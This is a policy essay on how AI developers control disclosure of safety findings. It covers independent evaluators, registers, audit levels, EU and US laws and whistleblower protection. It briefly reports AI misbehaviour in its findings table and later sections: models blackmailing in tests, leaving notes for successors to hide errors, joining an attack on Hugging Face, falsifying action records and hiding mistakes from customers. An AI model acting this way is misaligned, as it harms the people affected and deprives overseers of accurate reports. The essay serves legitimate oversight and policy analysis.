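Written promises can still make withheld results easier to notice. If a developer has committed to testing every major model for hidden mistakes and a system card omits the result, readers can infer that it was unfavourable, as Grossman and Milgrom would expect. If the developer has promised only to test "as appropriate", readers can't tell whether it ran the test. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of flexible wording in most of the plans, often for major decisions such as pausing development. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified kinds of risk. Findings about such risks would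 be the easiest to withhold, because no reader would be expecting them.

Even complete disclosure would leave gaps. Casper and colleagues list selective disclosure as one of several biases in the evidence on AI. Another is that researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. Openly insulting answers are easier to count than subtle prejudice in how a model describes different groups of people, so a developer could publish every test it ran and still say little about subtle prejudice.

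### Bad news that developers published

Developers have also published, or let others publish, many findings that made them look bad. Publication is stronger evidence of openness when the developer could have kept the finding quiet.

| Finding | Who published it | Could the developer have withheld it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models blackmailed people in tests | Anthropic | Yes. It ran the tests itself |
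| GPT-5.6 Sol left notes advising later versions to hide errors | OpenAI | Probably. The behaviour appeared during training |
| About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators | No. The victim knew about the attack |
| Some of those agents falsified records of their actions | Investigators from METR and Redwood Research | Probably. OpenAI could redact non-public information |
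| Anthropic's public risk report understated the pace of its AI development | METR | In part. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence but not the conclusion |
| GPT-6 Astra took over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear. The institute relies on voluntary access |

The first two cases are the strongest evidence of openness, because few people outside the companies could have discovered the behaviour. OpenAI's decision not to redact the falsified records is also good evidence.

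The UK institute's result is harder to classify. A model that can break into a well-defended network is dangerous but also impressive, so its developer may not mind customers hearing about it. The same is often true of other results from tests of dangerous abilities. A finding that a model lies to its users about failed work has no such appeal, so a developer's willingness to publish results about dangerous abilities is a poor guide to how it handles findings of dishonesty.

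Publishing bad behaviour from an artificial test can be less damaging to a developer than publishing bad behaviour from real use. Anthropic's finding that Claude resorted to blackmail in tests embarrassed the company, but it also supported the company's argument that advanced AI needs careful regulation. A report that the current Claude had hidden mistakes from thousands of paying customers would be more damaging and would not support that argument.

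These cases show that developers don't suppress every unwelcome finding. But outsiders can't tell from them what proportion developers suppress, because outsiders see only the published findings. Suppose a developer publishes five worrying findings in a year. Those reports would look the same whether it had made five such findings and published them all, or made 500 and published 1%.

The proportion of findings published could also be misleading. A developer that made 20 worrying findings might publish the 15 mildest and withhold the 5 most serious. It would have published 75% of them, compared with 25% in the example at the start of this section, but readers would know nothing about the problems most likely to hurt someone.

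Outsiders could roughly estimate what share of its safety findings a developer publishes by looking at faults they discover independently. Suppose academics find 10 faults in released models, and court documents later show that the developer already knew about all 10 but had published only 4. That would suggest the developer publishes about 40% of the faults of that kind that it finds. The share for all its findings is probably lower, because this estimate leaves out models used only inside the company, where faults are easiest to keep secret.

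## Which rules would reduce developers' control over findings?

If academics could test public models without risking their accounts, developers would still decide who sees an unreleased one. If the law opened unreleased models to inspectors, the inspectors might still need permission to publish. Researchers and legislators have proposed several remedies, and each leaves the developer some control:

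| Remedy | What would change | What the developer would still control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor for uninvited testing | Researchers could run prohibited tests on public models without losing their accounts or facing a lawsuit | Unreleased models and all deeper access |
| Contracts without a veto | Evaluators would decide what their reports conclude and could describe their limits | Who gets a contract, and what they see |
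| Public register of assessments begun | Readers would know when a result was missing | The missing result itself |
| Evaluators chosen or paid by someone else | A developer could not reward a lenient evaluator with more work | Access during the assessment |
| Access by legal right | A developer could not lawfully refuse an authorised inspector | Publication, unless the law covers that too |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees could report a danger to certain bodies without losing their jobs | Anything staff do not know or will not report |

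### Permission to test public models

Support for a safe harbor grew after Longpre and colleagues proposed one in March 2024. In October 2024, Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside testing, with speakers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Many speakers agreed that testers needed more legal and technical protection, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024). Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow established good practice, so that someone is still liable if a test causes harm.

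The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already contains a safe harbor of this kind. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against certain outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing customers' data, and follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws. The company normally cannot use that procedure to delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the company selects these evaluators, using criteria it publishes, and the code does not protect researchers the company turns down.

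Someone has to do this selection to keep attackers out. The seed industry left much of it to universities. Within about a year of the entomologists' complaint in 2009, seed companies and scientists agreed on principles for research on seed already on sale. A company could sign one licence with a university, whose scientists could then compare crops and publish without asking permission for each study. The agreement did not cover seed still in development. There is little evidence of how well companies have kept to the agreement, and most of it comes from the scientists and companies involved.

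An AI developer could sign a similar licence with a university, which would vet its own researchers and discipline anyone who misused the access. The licence would not help people outside universities, such as Reid Southen, the artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended.

### Contracts without a veto

Six days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, an industry group of evaluators published an open letter on how to make such work credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

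- Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company admits several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish their evidence. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety.
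- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would continue after one.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, organizations that would benefit from better access and funding. More than 200 people had signed, according to Transluce's *Governance*.

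The conditions were not as firm a minimum as the title suggests. Transluce founded the Forum and its chief executive signed the letter, yet two months later it accepted a pilot at OpenAI that did not include employee-level access. It may reasonably have preferred some access to none. But if evaluators accept less whenever a developer offers less, the letter gives developers little reason to improve their terms.

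The Forum had already published a more detailed standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. METR and Transluce have used it, and SecureBio follows an expanded version in all its assessments. One question in AEF-1 is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that an evaluator could honestly answer no while negotiating a job with the developer. This happened in METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about the job talks even though the checklist had no question about them. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

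Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly stop a developer's competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. He does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and it is unclear whether Anthropic still holds the shares. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose such a stake but would not bar it from serving as an assessor.

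*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI policy research centre GovAI, proposes terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. The evaluators would stay permanently, because a developer that commissions occasional reviews may choose moments when it expects good results. They could see relevant information by default, and the developer would have to give a reason for each refusal. Charnock and colleagues prefer disclosure and waiting periods to a complete ban on past ties to developers, because a ban would exclude many of the people who know how to examine a large model.

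Charnock and colleagues consider four levels of public disclosure: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not a finding just because it disliked it. The evaluator would say whether the redactions affected its conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for declining the others.

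They also discuss a weaker arrangement, an "exit clause", that would let a developer block the findings, but the public would still learn the review's purpose and dates. Readers would at least know that findings existed, unlike in METR's pilot in early 2026. Without an exit clause, a developer with something to hide might not agree to a review.

Publication has little effect if nobody at the company acts on the findings, a risk that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also raises. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report first to a named senior employee and take serious or unresolved concerns to the board. They also want later agreements to let evaluators go to a government body if the board fails to act. METR apparently had no such procedure when it tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks. Anthropic fixed one serious bug within 24 hours, but METR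 would have had no formal way to object if Anthropic had refused. Reporting to a government could help most when the developer has redacted the evidence, because officials could read what the public cannot. It could also make developers less willing to invite evaluators, as the GovAI paper acknowledges.

Medical journals have tried, without a law, to stop sponsors from vetoing publication. In 2001 the editors of several leading journals announced that they would not publish a trial if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert (2005) then surveyed the officials who negotiate these contracts at American medical schools. More than 85% said their office would reject a clause that let the sponsor revise the article or decide whether to publish it. But half would let the sponsor draft the article, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical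 analyses. The survey recorded what officials said they would accept, so the contracts they signed may have given sponsors more control.

The editors had some power because researchers need to publish in their journals. AI evaluators can publish on their own websites, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. If an evaluator refuses to give the developer a veto over publication, the developer can hire another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before. Those evaluators are probably the least able to refuse, because they have not yet built a reputation.

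### How far readers could trust the result

An evaluator who is completely free to publish may still have seen very little. Brundage and colleagues address this with four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
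| 1 | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Intentional concealment; differences between written policy and practice |
| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Negligence; selective reporting of favourable test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that defeats the auditors' monitoring |
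| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Completely new ways to evade checks |

They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. A level 2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's tests and read its records, so it could notice if a system card included only the best results, which a level 1 auditor would probably miss.

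GovAI's proposal resembles level 3 in length and access to staff, but it starts with only three subjects, all about the developer's internal use of AI: how the developer monitors its AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models are aligned. At level 3, auditors could examine anything, and the developer could not pay them. Charnock and colleagues rule out only significant commercial ties and payments that depend on the findings.

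The evaluators' letter and the two papers agree on many points, but they are not independent of one another. Stephen Casper and Markus Anderljung, for example, co-wrote both papers and signed the letter.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that if a developer withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. At present, an AI evaluator that cannot see the records usually reports that it reached no conclusion, which a developer may prefer to an unfavourable one.

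### A public list of assessments

If a register listed each evaluation's developer, evaluator, question and planned measure before anyone knew the outcome, readers could count the missing results. Existing proposals come close. GovAI's second level of disclosure would include the purpose and dates of each review. Brundage and colleagues suggest a public website listing each company's lead auditor and latest audit conclusions, but the site would also need start dates to show which results were missing.

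Medicine has tried registration on a large scale. In 2004, leading journals announced that they would publish new trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Between May and October 2005, when the rule took effect, the number of trials on the main American register rose by 73%, from 13,153 to 22,714.

Getting companies and universities to report results was harder. A 2007 American law requires them to post the results of many clinical trials within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had been reported on time and 64% had been reported at all. The regulator could impose fines of more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

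Some researchers also changed what they measured. Mathieu and colleagues (2009) compared 147 properly registered trials with the published articles and found that the main outcomes differed in 31%. A register of AI assessments would therefore have to record the planned measure, so that readers would notice if an evaluator registered a count of hidden mistakes and later reported only how often users were satisfied.

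A developer could object that its staff run thousands of automated tests and that listing them all would be useless. The register could cover only outside assessments and the internal tests that the developer plans to cite in a system card. An entry might also reveal an unreleased model to competitors, but the developer could use a codename until release.

Medical journals require researchers to register clinical trials in advance, but AI has no equivalent body to make developers register safety tests. Government buyers could perhaps fill this gap by ignoring results from tests that weren't registered in advance. This would make favorable results from unregistered tests less useful to developers, though it wouldn't force them to publish unfavorable ones.

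### Someone else to choose and pay

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many evaluators are small enough to depend on the companies they assess. They compare these evaluators with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books. They prefer the model of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which began when more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865.

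The best evidence for this remedy comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

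The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of payment alone mattered. AI evaluations would also be harder to recheck. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model hid a mistake or failed to notice it.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. In some other industries, auditors' independence comes into question when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. That threshold may be too strict for a specialised evaluator because there are so few leading AI developers.

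Evaluators paid from a central fund would still depend on developers for access. METR has ample funding and still admits that its relationships with developers influence what it publishes. An outside body would have to assign the evaluators as well as pay them. A developer could then object that it had to show its most valuable secrets to people it had not chosen and might not trust. The outside body could let developers reject an evaluator for a specific security reason, and publish how often each developer did so.

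Charitable funding can also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that members of the AI Evaluator Forum have substantial ties to the AI industry through billionaires and their foundations. A public body could instead collect a fee from all large developers and distribute it to evaluators. This would avoid the conflicts created by both charitable funding and direct payments from developers, but evaluators would then depend on politicians for their budget.

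### What the law requires

The developers' own association describes outside assessment as something to use "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum (2025)), and several companies' safety policies contain similar wording. A law could take that choice away from them, but most current measures do so only in part:

| Measure | Access for outsiders | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | For the European Commission and experts it appoints | None |
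| EU code of practice (voluntary) | For evaluators the developer selects | For some of them, normally after at most 30 business days |
| California SB 53 | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only for an auditor the developer hires | None in the audit requirement |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Only for an auditor or evaluator the company agrees to work with | None reported |

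Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the strongest right of access. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate serious risks, or to check whether a company complies with the law if its documents do not establish this. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine a company that refuses, by up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

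A draft of the detailed rules would let the Commission request model weights, the systems that run the model, and every level of access a company gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed this list because it would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission could see. An expert with this access could look for training rewards that taught a model to hide its mistakes. But the expert would work for the Commission and have to protect trade secrets, so the public would learn only what the Commission released.

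The EU code explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. It is voluntary, according to its chairs' introduction to Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators for models that pose the most serious risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on who should count as qualified and independent (European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). Signatories describe the outside evaluations in their reports to regulators, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, but the public may see only a summary.

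American state laws focus on what developers disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must include how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could comply by reporting that none were. Developers can redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI, by default every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure rules and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents.

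Illinois's SB 315, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, adds a requirement that large developers hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. This audit could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. It would be less useful if the developer had promised little, and flexible promises are common in these frameworks.

Two other Californian proposals dealt with auditors. In the versions legislators debated in 2025, SB 813 would have created private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. These bills could have raised the quality of audits, but they would not have given researchers access to a model without the developer's invitation.

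In the White House Accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Accord is voluntary, so a company that broke this promise would face public criticism but no legal penalty.

None of these measures lets an academic demand access to an unreleased model and publish the results. The EU's Digital Services Act comes much closer to this for large social networks and search engines. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the project concerns a serious risk to society and that the researcher is independent of commercial interests. The regulator can then order the company to provide internal data. The company can object that this would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose another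 way to supply the data. The researcher has to commit to publishing the results free of charge, so the company cannot require a veto over publication as a condition of access.

At first, large platforms complied poorly with the Act's simpler rule on access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. X's terms of service barred them from collecting public data automatically. The procedure for accessing internal data opened only in late October 2025, so there is less evidence of how well it works.

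A similar law for AI could let a university team study the training records of a model that hides its mistakes. The law's main weakness would probably be delay, since customers might move to a newer model before the regulator settled the developer's objections. To address this, the law could let the regulator approve researchers in advance and require developers to keep old models and records available.

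### Protection for employees

Employees may be the only people who know that a finding exists. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting certain dangers to California's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU code requires its signatories to protect whistleblowers too.

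SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reported that a chatbot hid mistakes from paying customers might not qualify for protection unless the developer had also broken another part of the law. The law also does not cover disclosures to METR, Apollo or a journalist. It would therefore do little to help researchers in the position of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whose dispute with OpenAI partly concerned their contacts with outside safety organisations.

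Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of people whom employees may tell about dangers. Developers would have reason to object, because an employee could reveal a valuable secret along with a real danger, and the company could not make it secret again. The law could limit the protection to evaluators who already have a confidentiality agreement with that developer. An OpenAI engineer could then speak to Apollo's team without being on OpenAI's list of authorised staff.

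Embedded evaluators may also need protection. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators' contracts to preserve any legal right to report wrongdoing, and to protect them from retaliation by their own employer as well as the developer. An evaluation organisation that depends on a developer's goodwill could have reason to keep an employee quiet.
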